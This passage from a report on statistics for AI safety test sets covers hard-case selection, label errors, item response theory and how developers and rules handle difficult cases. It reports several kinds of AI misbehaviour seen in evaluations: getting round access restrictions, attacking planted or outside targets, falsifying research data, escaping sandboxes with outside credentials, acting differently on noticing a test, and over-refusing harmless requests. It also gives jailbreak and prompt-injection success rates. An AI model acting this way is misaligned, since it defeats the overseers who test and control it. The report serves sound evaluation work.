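This measure of coverage is unusually easy to check against later failures because it gives a numerical forecast. The team could use its first 150 failures to predict the next 50. If 12 kinds appeared only once among the 150, the forecast is that 8% of the next 50, or about four, will be of new kinds. If 15 are, users have probably changed their behaviour, or the original sample was too narrow. A close match would support the forecast only for failures that somebody notices, because a harmful request that passes the classifier and that nobody reports never enters the record.

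### Capture–recapture: how much do two teams overlap?

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them, release them and then catch a second batch. If most of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake. Testers can do the same with two teams that look for failures separately:

estimated number of kinds = (kinds found by team A × kinds found by team B) / kinds found by both

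Suppose team A finds 40 kinds of failure and team B finds 30, with 20 in common. Team A found 20 of team B's 30 kinds, which suggests that it finds about two-thirds of all kinds. Its 40 kinds would then be about two-thirds of the total, so the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60 kinds. Together, the teams found 50 different kinds, so about 10 remain unseen. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, and a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 50 to 70.

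The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, so that a kind missed by one has the usual chance of being found by the other. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose there are 100 kinds of failure, but 40 occur only in languages that neither team speaks. The teams search among the other 60 and get the results above. The formula still gives 60, so they believe that 10 kinds remain unfound when the true number is 50. Two teams that use the same language model to write their attacks could have a similar problem, because the model may never suggest certain approaches.

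The estimate can be too low even if the teams have no contact and no shared background, because some kinds of failure are harder to find than others. Suppose each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 40 easy kinds and a 10% chance of finding each of 60 hard ones. On average, each team finds 38 kinds, with about 26 in common, almost all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 55. Together the teams have found about 50, so they expect only about five more, but another 50 or so remain, most of them hard.

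The estimate will instead be far too high if one team concentrates on fraud and the other on weapons, because their findings will have little in common. The teams also have to agree on which failures are the same kind. With stricter matching, the overlap in the first example might fall from 20 to 15, and the estimate would rise from 60 to 80.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, by Lionel Briand, Khaled El Emam and colleagues (2000), tested capture–recapture formulas against known numbers of defects, using data from real inspections in which several people had checked the same documents. With too few inspectors, none of the formulas was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. The paper recommends a formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. A safety team with only two groups of testers should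 therefore read an estimate of "10 kinds unseen" as "probably at least 10". A third or fourth group with different languages and tools would improve the estimate.

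## How should hard cases be found and labelled?

Once a safety team knows which kinds of hard case it wants to test, it has to collect examples and decide the right answer for each. The collection method can favour one system over another, and the team's answers are least reliable for the hardest cases.

### Where hard cases come from

Past failures are the obvious first source of hard cases. Commey recommends adding similar cases to the test set whenever a system fails in use, and recording whether each case is synthetic, sampled from real use or derived from a failure. But logs include only the failures that somebody noticed. Near misses, such as harmful requests that a classifier only just blocked, are easier to collect, but the classifier's own scores determine which requests count as near misses. Reviewers can avoid both problems by reading a random sample of the messages the classifier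 passed, but this takes a lot of work. If one in 1,000 of those messages is harmful, they have to read about 10,000 to find 10.

Expert red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system fail, can find kinds of failure that nobody had listed. But they tend to try approaches they already know, and their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users will cause a failure. If they save only the attempts that worked, the test set will fit the weaknesses of the system they attacked. They should keep the unsuccessful attempts too, since a request that one classifier catches may get past another.

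Language models can write cases in bulk. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, used GPT-4 to write 3,000 dangerous documents that look safe, 2,500 safe ones that look dangerous and 900 boundary cases. The documents were meant to train a system that finds sensitive files, but testers could make test cases the same way. Generated cases can be milder than real ones, as Oak found with its lesson planner, and automatic labels for them are often wrong. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), three people judged each of 1,000 generated pairs of images and captions. The majority agreed with the automatic safety label for 86% of the captions and 81% of the images.

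Look-alikes are most useful in pairs that differ in one detail. "How can I find out where my sister lives? We lost touch years ago" is a harmless request. It becomes alarming if the second sentence is "She moved to get away from me." A classifier that blocks both messages gets half the items right but no complete pairs, so a tester who counts pairs can see that it missed the difference. This method is limited because authors can vary only the details they think of.

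A team can also run several automated judges and keep the cases on which they disagree. This method collects many borderline cases along with the hard ones, and it misses any case that all the judges get wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine LLM judges were all wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test, and this method would miss all of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

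### Selection by failure

Suppose classifiers A, B and C each miss 10% of 1,000 harmful requests, and their misses are independent. The three are equally good, but C will look better than A and B on a hard set built from the requests that A or B missed.

| Test set | A's recall | B's recall | C's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 requests | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The 100 that A missed | 0% | 90% | 90% |
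| The 100 that B missed | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| The 190 that A or B missed | 47% | 47% | 90% |

Classifier A scores 0% by construction on a test set made up of its own misses. Pooling the misses of A and B treats those two equally but makes both look far worse than C, which had no part in the selection. Real classifiers share some mistakes, which makes the gap smaller. If B also missed 60 of A's 100 misses, B would score 40% on them, while A would still score 0%.

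The same bias can make a system appear to improve. Suppose a model's answers vary and it mishandles each request 10% of the time. A team saves the requests that the model mishandled in one test and runs the unchanged model on them again. The model will now handle about 90% of them well. A team that tests a new version on the old version's failures should therefore rerun the old version on them as well.

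*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used each of 18 models in turn to filter easy examples out of four tests of language understanding, then tested all 18 on what remained. The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model. On one test, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

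However, the models' ranking depended on which one had done the filtering. Models typically fell several places on sets they had filtered themselves, and none rose. The filtering and the final test used separately trained copies of each model, so the bias also affects models closely related to the one that did the filtering.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in a set that people had written to fool a particular model. That model scored well below chance on it, while most other models scored near chance. The researchers had few such sets to examine, but the result suggests that red-teaming one system can produce a test that is unfair to it.

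### Choosing cases without favouring one system

The simplest remedy is to choose cases by a property that doesn't depend on any system's answers. For harmful requests, this could be the language or the number of messages over which a plan is spread. The FDA's advice to use images known to challenge clinicians follows the same approach. People can be wrong about which properties make a case hard, but that mistake won't favour one classifier over another in the way that choosing cases by a classifier's failures does.

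A team can also use other systems' mistakes to find hard cases, as long as it never scores a system on cases chosen because that system got them wrong. In the example, B scores 90% on the cases A missed and A scores 90% on the cases B missed, which correctly shows that they are equally good.

This works best when the systems are unrelated, and such systems are hard to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those that share a developer or a base architecture. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The formula for reworded requests gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5, so the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate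 judges, including those from different companies. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models made correlated errors.

A request that many different systems miss is probably hard for systems in general, unless its label is wrong.

### Difficulty estimated from many systems

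Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for testing people, estimates the difficulty of each question from the answers of many test-takers. For a safety test, the questions are requests and the test-takers are models. A common version of the theory uses this formula:

probability of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's safety level, *b* is the request's difficulty and *a* is the request's discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. When θ equals *b*, the model has a 50% chance of answering safely. If *a* is 2, a model one unit above the request's difficulty has an 88% chance and a model one unit below has a 12% chance. If *a* is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of the model's safety level.

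A program estimates all these numbers together from a table of which models answered which requests safely. A team can then divide the requests into levels of difficulty and draw some from each. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) includes a method that takes requests in turn from four such levels. With dozens of models in the table, no single one has much influence on which requests count as hard. The team can also leave the system under test and closely related models out of the table.

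*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. A single safety scale explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three scales explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless requests that resemble them. A team should therefore estimate difficulty separately for harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses almost everything will score well on the harmful requests and badly on the harmless ones.

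Even 192 models is a small number for this kind of analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and picked the 25 requests with the highest discrimination in one half. On one benchmark, those requests kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. A statistical correction raised this to 68%.

The researchers had to discard requests that every model passed or every model failed, because these don't help to distinguish the models. This is a more serious limitation for safety testing, since a request that every current model mishandles may be the most important one in the collection. A team that uses IRT to choose cases should keep the requests that every model failed in a separate stratum, after checking their labels.

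### 800 cases that GPT-5 found uncertain

In *RADAR*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a set of hard cases to test automated judges of chatbot safety. They ran 17 published types of jailbreak against four chat models and collected the requests and replies. GPT-5 sorted these into successful attacks, failed attacks and uncertain cases. The researchers kept only the uncertain ones, asked three experts to label them, and used 800 as the test set. They then tested GPT-5 and other judges on this set.

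| Judge | Accuracy on the 800 cases | Accuracy on a public red-teaming set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 89.6% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.6% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.5% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5 | 87.2% | 84.8% |
| Grok-3 | 84.1% | 83.7% |

GPT-5 was the best single judge on the public set but came fifth on the set it had helped to select. Its role in the selection could explain the drop, though the two sets also differ in other ways. GPT-5 scored only 76.0% on its own replies, which could mean that it favours itself or that those replies were harder to judge. Claude Sonnet 4's score of 66.5% on the same replies supports the second explanation.

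Choosing cases by a judge's uncertainty is milder than choosing them by its failures, because an uncertain judge can still be right. When GPT-5 had to choose between safe and unsafe, it was right 87.2% of the time. But this method leaves out GPT-5's confident mistakes, which are the more dangerous kind when a judge works without human review. If GPT-5 confidently mistook a successful attack for a failed one, the experts never saw that case.

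The overall accuracy figures also hide poor performance on unsafe replies. Llama 3.1's overall accuracy was 89.6%, but it recognised only 69.6% of replies with explicit risks and 43.5% of those with hidden ones. If all three figures are right, at most about a third of the 800 replies are unsafe, but Chen and colleagues don't give the proportion.

The labels come from a majority vote of the three experts. The researchers checked 50 of the cases and found that all three experts agreed on 47 (94%). With so small a sample, the true rate of full agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%, so the experts may have disagreed on as few as 10 or as many as 130 of the 800 cases. The researchers' own system, in which four models debate each case, scored 97.4%, or about 21 errors. Differences between the highest-scoring judges could therefore depend on how the experts settled their disagreements.

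### When the label is wrong

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 requests labelled harmful, but 40 of them are harmless. A classifier misses 2% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It lets through about 19 of the 960 harmful requests and about 39 of the 40 harmless ones. The tester counts all 58 as misses, so the classifier appears to miss 5.8% of harmful requests, nearly three times the true rate.

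Wrong labels can also reverse a comparison. Suppose another classifier was trained on data with the same labelling mistakes, so it flags all 40 harmless requests. It misses 4% of the harmful ones, twice as many as the first classifier, but its measured miss rate is only 3.8%.

If the team saves the first classifier's 58 apparent misses as hard cases, two-thirds of them will have the wrong label. The proportion would be higher with a better classifier. One that made each kind of mistake only 0.5% of the time would have about 45 apparent misses, of which about 40 would be label errors.

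Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found this pattern in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. Guo checked the original labels of its 50,000 test images against labels that other researchers had since assigned by hand. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all images, for 28% of those that one common classifier got wrong, and for 61% of those that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Only 11% of this last group were images a tester would want, showing a single, correctly labelled object that no model could name. Most of the other correctly labelled images in the group showed several objects, and models had often named one that wasn't the labelled object.

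These figures are for photographs with 1,000 possible labels, so they don't predict the error rate for harmful requests. But the mechanism is the same, and using more classifiers to select the cases makes the problem worse. Phang and colleagues saw a similar effect with text, where stronger filtering models left more examples on which human labellers had disagreed. They expected that combining several models would not solve this.

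Relabelling the failures helps. Guo took 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabelling projects confirmed as showing only the labelled object. Other models scored 22% on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, so the confirmed images were still hard. But Guo needed about 13 candidates for each confirmed image.

Tests that allow no misses need accurate labels. To show a miss rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 harmful requests without a miss. If 4% of the labels are wrong, about 12 of those requests are harmless, and a good classifier will almost certainly fail the test because it correctly allows at least one of them. The tester has to get the share of wrong labels well below the miss rate being tested, or review every apparent miss.

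### Expert panels and disagreement

Labels are least reliable for hard cases because the things that confuse a classifier, such as missing context and indirect language, often confuse people too. Taking a majority vote among experts also reduces the error rate proportionally less on hard cases. If three experts each independently mislabel 5% of easy requests, the majority will be wrong on 0.7%. If each independently mislabels 30% of hard requests, the majority will be wrong on 22%, or 16% with five experts.

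Sometimes the experts disagree because they have different rules in mind. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which combines seven safety benchmarks, notes that the benchmarks define unsafe content differently. *PolyGuard* (2025) labelled the same requests twice, once under each of two safety classifiers' written policies, because the labelling model's answers depended on its instructions. If a policy doesn't say whether a novelist may ask about poisons, the team has to write that rule first, because adding more experts won't settle the question.

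A sensible procedure is for each expert to label every case alone, without seeing the classifier's output. The panel then discusses the cases its members disagreed on. In the last step, called adjudication, a senior expert decides each of these cases or marks it as unsettled. If the team later reviews apparent misses, it should mix in some cases that the classifier got right and hide which are which. Otherwise, reviewers may look for reasons to excuse the misses.

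The raw share of labels on which experts agree can be misleading. If two people each marked 90% of requests as harmless at random, they would still agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two people agree on 90% of requests, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Commey describes values above 0.6 as substantial agreement and suggests revising the instructions if the value is below 0.4. The team should report agreement separately for hard cases, since high agreement on easy cases can hide disagreement on hard ones.

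The team should also publish each expert's vote and report how much the disputed cases affect the score. Suppose experts agree that 88 of 100 difficult requests are harmful and remain split on the other 12. The classifier blocks 80 of the 88 and 7 of the 12. Its recall is 91% if the disputed requests count as harmless and 87% if they count as harmful. If the release decision depends on that difference, the team needs to settle its policy on such requests before it tests more cases.

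Language models are cheap extra labellers, but nine model judges with correlated errors may provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Human labellers can also share blind spots, for instance if they all trained in the same field.

### From a hard test set to expected performance

If the team knows how common each kind of harmful request is in use, it can correct for a high share of hard cases in the test set. It takes the same weighted average as for easy and hard requests, with one term for each stratum:

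expected recall = sum, over all strata, of (share of harmful requests in use × recall in that stratum)

Suppose a team tests 200 harmful requests of each of three kinds.

| Kind of harmful request | Share of test set | Share in use | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 33% | 70% | 99% |
| Disguised | 33% | 20% | 80% |
| Spread over several messages | 33% | 10% | 60% |

Recall in the test set is 79.7%. Expected recall in use is 0.70 × 99% + 0.20 × 80% + 0.10 × 60%, or 91.3%, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. That margin doesn't include uncertainty about the shares.

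The calculation assumes that the test cases in each stratum resemble those that occur in use. If the team filled the "disguised" stratum with requests that this classifier had missed, the measured recall in that stratum would be too low, and no weighting could correct it. The false-alarm rate needs a separate calculation, using the share of each kind of harmless request.

The share of each kind of request is often the hardest part to obtain. Counting the harmful requests that a classifier blocked overstates the share of plain ones, because the classifier blocks them more reliably than disguised ones. Out of 1,000 harmful requests in the example, it would block 693 plain ones, 160 disguised ones and 60 spread over several messages. Using these counts as the shares would raise the estimated recall from 91.3% to 93.1%. Dividing each count by the recall for that kind recovers the true numbers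 of 700, 200 and 100. This correction works only if the test measured recall accurately and the classifier catches at least some requests of every kind.

If the team doesn't know the shares, it should report recall for each stratum and not present 79.7% as an estimate of performance in use. It can also report that expected recall is between 60% and 99% for any mix of these three kinds. If the team has good evidence that at least half of harmful requests are plainly worded, the lower limit rises to 79.5%. The team can then say which mix would make the classifier unacceptable and look for evidence about whether that mix is likely.

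### Hard cases become easy

A set of hard cases loses its value as systems improve. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models gave safe answers to more than 95% of the requests in a set Anthropic's red-teamers produced in 2022. On HarmBench, a newer benchmark, 19 models scored at least 95%. Item response theory could still rank the models near the top, but it relied on the few requests that some of them failed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their most informative requests may not stay informative for future models.

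Scores can also rise because a model has seen the test. Language models learn from web pages, which may include public benchmarks and their answers. Commey suggests checking whether a model can recite test cases word for word, testing it on reworded versions, and using material written after its training data ends. Removing exact copies from the training data isn't enough, because a model can also learn from a close paraphrase. Dobrovolskyi created a benchmark after training the document classifier and checked it for exact duplicates, but acknowledges that it could still overlap with the training data in style and content. The classifier scored 93.8% on a second test of 500 held-out documents, close to its 95.0% on the benchmark. However, most of those documents came from public collections that had also supplied training data, so this test doesn't rule out overlap either.

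Developers can fit a system to a test without training on it. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a classifier on the same 100 hard requests and keeps the one with the best score. If every version has a true recall of 80% and their results are independent, the best score will be about 87% by luck. Versions of one classifier usually make similar mistakes, so the overestimate would be smaller, but it grows as the team tries more versions.

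A tester can check whether a higher score reflects real progress by writing new cases of the same kinds and comparing the scores on old and new cases. If a classifier catches 95 of 100 old disguised requests but only 78 of 100 new ones, it has probably adapted to the old requests. If the new cases come from different authors, the tester also needs to check that they aren't harder, for example by running an older classifier on both sets.

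These problems are the main argument for hidden test sets. An independent tester keeps the cases secret and gives developers only summary results, which makes it much harder for them to train on the cases or tune against them. The cases aren't fully secret if the tester has to send them to a model on the developer's servers. A developer can also learn something from summary scores by requesting them many times, so the tester should limit the number of attempts.

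Outsiders can't find the mistakes in a hidden test set. This matters most for hard cases, because so many of their labels may be wrong. One solution is to replace part of the set regularly and publish the retired cases with the experts' votes. Outsiders can then check those labels while the current cases stay secret.

Replacing cases makes scores from different years harder to compare, since the new cases may be easier or harder than the old ones. The tester can keep some old cases in each new set and run a few older models on every new set. Item response theory can then place old and new cases on the same scale, because it estimates a model's safety level even when different models have answered different cases.

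## Do AI safety test sets contain enough hard cases, and does any rule demand it?

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models on cases they describe as difficult, and both report some results by type of harm. But some of those results don't include the number of cases, so outsiders can't tell how tightly the test bounds the failure rate. The main AI laws and standards call for suitable test data or rigorous evaluation, but none sets a minimum number of hard cases.

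### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The Production Benchmarks in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra consist of difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI reports the share of safe responses in each category of harm. It tests the model without its usual external safeguards, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour. The description of the set gives neither the number of conversations nor a margin of error. Without at least one of these, readers can't tell whether a small difference between two models in one category could be due to chance.

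OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for another set, which contains jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote these prompts under instructions to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, as OpenAI says it expected. Writing prompts this way is a form of selection by failure, so the comparison favours Astra.

Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. These prompts help to show whether Astra has learned to do more than recognise the attacks it was trained on. The comparison with the older models is still unfair, because this attacker also targeted those models. OpenAI's longer jailbreak tests come closer to a fair comparison, because the attackers read each answer and adapt to the model they are attacking. A model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt,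 much as a face-recognition system under the FIDO scheme has to resist every type of fake.

Results on prompt injection show how much the choice of test matters. Astra withstood 99.79% of the attacks in OpenAI's own test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. Repeated attempts explain part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%, and the rest probably comes from differences between the two sets of attacks.

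### Rates with and without counts

OpenAI also tested its models in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely. The table shows some results for models without OpenAI's written policy on when to ask the user for approval.

| Unsafe outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% |
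| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |

Reporting the strata separately is useful here because Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions is twice its overall rate. But OpenAI's table doesn't include the number of tasks in each row. If 100 tasks could have ended in a destructive action, the 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. If 3,000 could have, it rules out anything above about 0.1%.

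Elsewhere, OpenAI cautions against reading too much into its zero results. In one test, it gave models extremely hard hacking challenges and planted an easier target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI notes that the test covers two planted services during unusually hard challenges, so it is limited evidence about other tasks. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to stress that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

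One of its tests does come with the necessary counts. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra produce the final step of each. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the tasks are independent, Astra's true rate of such flags on this kind of work is probably between 0.04% and 0.09%. The monitor flagged nothing at the highest severity, which suggests that the rate of those flags is below about one in 18,000.

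In a deliberately difficult test, by contrast, Astra tried to get round a warning or an access restriction in 19% of runs. The two results are compatible because the difficult test always puts a barrier in the model's way and mostly involves low stakes, while the simulation covers ordinary work and counts only serious misbehaviour. Publishing both kinds of result resembles the FDA's suggestion to test imaging software on both an enriched set and a consecutive one.

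### Ten thousand runs of one situation

Outside organisations tested Astra too. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, placed it in a simulated research project and checked whether it falsified data. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, so the true rate in that situation is probably between 0.10% and 0.27%. A test of 100 runs would most likely have found nothing. (GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100.)

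That precision applies to one scenario, and Apollo had six scenarios and three days to test them. Running one scenario 10,000 times is like testing a classifier on thousands of versions of one request. It measures a rare failure in that scenario well but doesn't cover any other scenarios.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that a small change to a scenario can greatly change a model's behavior. It gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which the model seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A test set with only one of these versions would give a very different impression of Astra depending on which one it included.

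Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because of this and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Adding hard cases could make the problem worse if extreme situations look more artificial. OpenAI suggests that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded be treated much like tests it saw during training.

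### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has also had to replace tests that became too easy. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi called the company's test of harmful requests saturated after the model scored 99.78%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic added assessments it described as more difficult.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results by subject. In longer conversations, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and on covert influence campaigns. An average across subjects could have hidden both changes. Anthropic notes that a slight drop on election questions was within the margin of error.

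Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its automated behavioural audit, but acknowledges that the testing still has limits. The audit used about 2,000 scenarios, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). Attempts to get round restrictions fell by about 85% compared with Opus 5. A total of 2,000 can still leave few scenarios of each kind. If 40 of them gave the model a chance to delete files without permission and it never did, that would only show that it does so less than about 7% of the time.

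A later test concentrated on one kind of failure, escaping from a sandbox, which is an isolated environment meant to contain the model. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks were impossible without escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. With this many scenarios, the drop from 39% is clear, but the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is only about four scenarios and could easily be chance. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

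The same release also changed the safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models are the same underneath, but Fable, the version open to everyone, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. In early testing, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's. Anthropic says the new classifiers are as robust as the old ones, but the drop in blocked requests isn't enough to show this. Suppose the old classifiers blocked 1,000 requests, of which 50 were harmful, and the new ones block 450 of the same requests. Those 450 might include all 50 harmful requests or only 25. To find out whether the new classifiers miss more harmful requests, a tester would have to run both versions on the same difficult ones.

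Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported its automated safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, without giving the number of test cases. Readers could see whether a score had gone up or down, but not how many failures there were or whether the difference was more than noise.

### Public test sets

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. The first full version, released in December 2024, has 24,000 prompts written by people, covering 12 hazards that include violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Half of the prompts are public, for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official tests.

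Systems receive one of five grades. To earn the top grade, a system must give unsafe answers to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts, which means fewer than 12 of the 12,000 hidden prompts. The other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference based on existing models, much as European rules compare some blood tests with the state of the art. Each hazard has an average of 1,000 prompts, so a perfect score on one hazard rules out a failure rate above 0.3%, but only for the mix of prompts in the set. If only 50 of the 1,000 are hard, a system with a perfect score could still fail on almost 6% of hard prompts.

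MLCommons developed a separate test for jailbreaks. In a preliminary version from October 2025, adding jailbreaks to the prompts lowered the safety scores of 39 models by about 20 percentage points on average. This is direct evidence that a large standard test set can make a system look much safer than a harder set does.

Classifiers show the same pattern on WildGuardTest, a public set from the Allen Institute for AI. It has about 1,700 prompts, some plain and some adversarial, labeled by human annotators. Its developers reported results for each group separately. Llama Guard 2's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was about half as high on adversarial prompts as on plain ones.

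ToxicChat contains about 10,000 messages that real users sent to the chatbot Vicuna. About 7% are toxic and about 2% are attempted jailbreaks. The half of the set used for testing has roughly 100 jailbreaks. Even if a classifier caught them all, its true failure rate on such messages could be 3%. The messages also date from 2023, and jailbreaks have changed a great deal since then.

The table applies the three meanings of "enough" to a developer's set and a public one.

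| Question | OpenAI's Production Benchmarks | AILuminate's hidden prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the set contain some cases of each known kind? | Several categories of harm, all with difficult cases | All 12 of its hazards, with jailbreaks in a separate test |
| Are there enough of each kind to bound its failure rate? | Number of cases not disclosed in the description | Yes for a hazard as a whole, but the number of hard prompts is not disclosed |
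| Is the list of kinds complete? | Unknown. Real use can reveal new kinds, but only if somebody notices the failure | Unknown. The list is fixed in advance |

### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act cover data and accuracy, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A chatbot's safety classifier would not usually be high-risk. The EU has also postponed these duties. According to a National Law Review article of July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

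Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. It doesn't require hard or rare cases, and a representative set may contain very few of them. A regulator has some basis for asking for more, because other parts of the article require developers to assess whether they have enough suitable data, identify gaps, and account for the setting in which people will use the system.

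Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. It also requires systems to withstand attacks, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. A developer would need adversarial cases to show this, but the article doesn't specify how many or require a separate accuracy figure for hard cases. Article 9 requires developers to test against measures and thresholds they set in advance. A developer could set a threshold for overall recall and reach it mainly with easy cases, although a regulator might object that the threshold was inappropriate.

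The EU could set minimum numbers of hard cases without passing a new act. The minimums for HIV and hepatitis tests come from "common specifications", which the European Commission adopted under the law on laboratory tests. Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications for AI if suitable standards are not available. A specification for one type of high-risk system could include a table of required cases, like the table for each infection.

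Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under the code, developers should run scientifically rigorous evaluations that measure what they are supposed to measure and whose results hold outside the test. They should also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, which is relevant to the problem of incomplete lists.

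The code has no minimum for hard cases either. Developers must give the EU's AI Office at least five random examples from each relevant evaluation. The office could learn from these that a test is crude, but it would learn little about the test's hard cases. If 5% of the cases are hard, there is a 77% chance that five random examples include none.

### American guidance and international standards

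The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two documents on AI evaluation in early 2026. NIST AI 800-2, a draft for public comment, gives voluntary advice on choosing and running automated benchmarks and reporting the results. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and shows how to estimate the second with a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty. This would help a safety team report its uncertainty honestly. Neither document requires a particular number or share of hard cases.

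The ISO/IEC 42119 series is an international effort to standardise AI testing. Part 2, a technical specification from 2025, explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI systems. Under those standards, testers should put the most effort where the risks are greatest, which is a reason to test dangerous hard cases more heavily, but testers decide for themselves how many are enough. Other parts, including one on red-teaming, were still in preparation when part 2 came out.

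### Should a minimum be compulsory?

Most of the arguments on both sides come from the disputes over medical tests and the developers' warnings about their results. These aren't a direct debate about AI safety tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic take no position on a compulsory minimum in the documents described here.

One argument for a minimum is that it would make results comparable. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different system cards, because its policies, graders and test data change. Scores from different companies are even harder to compare. If one company advertises recall of 98% and another 91%, a customer can't tell whether the first has a better classifier or an easier test.

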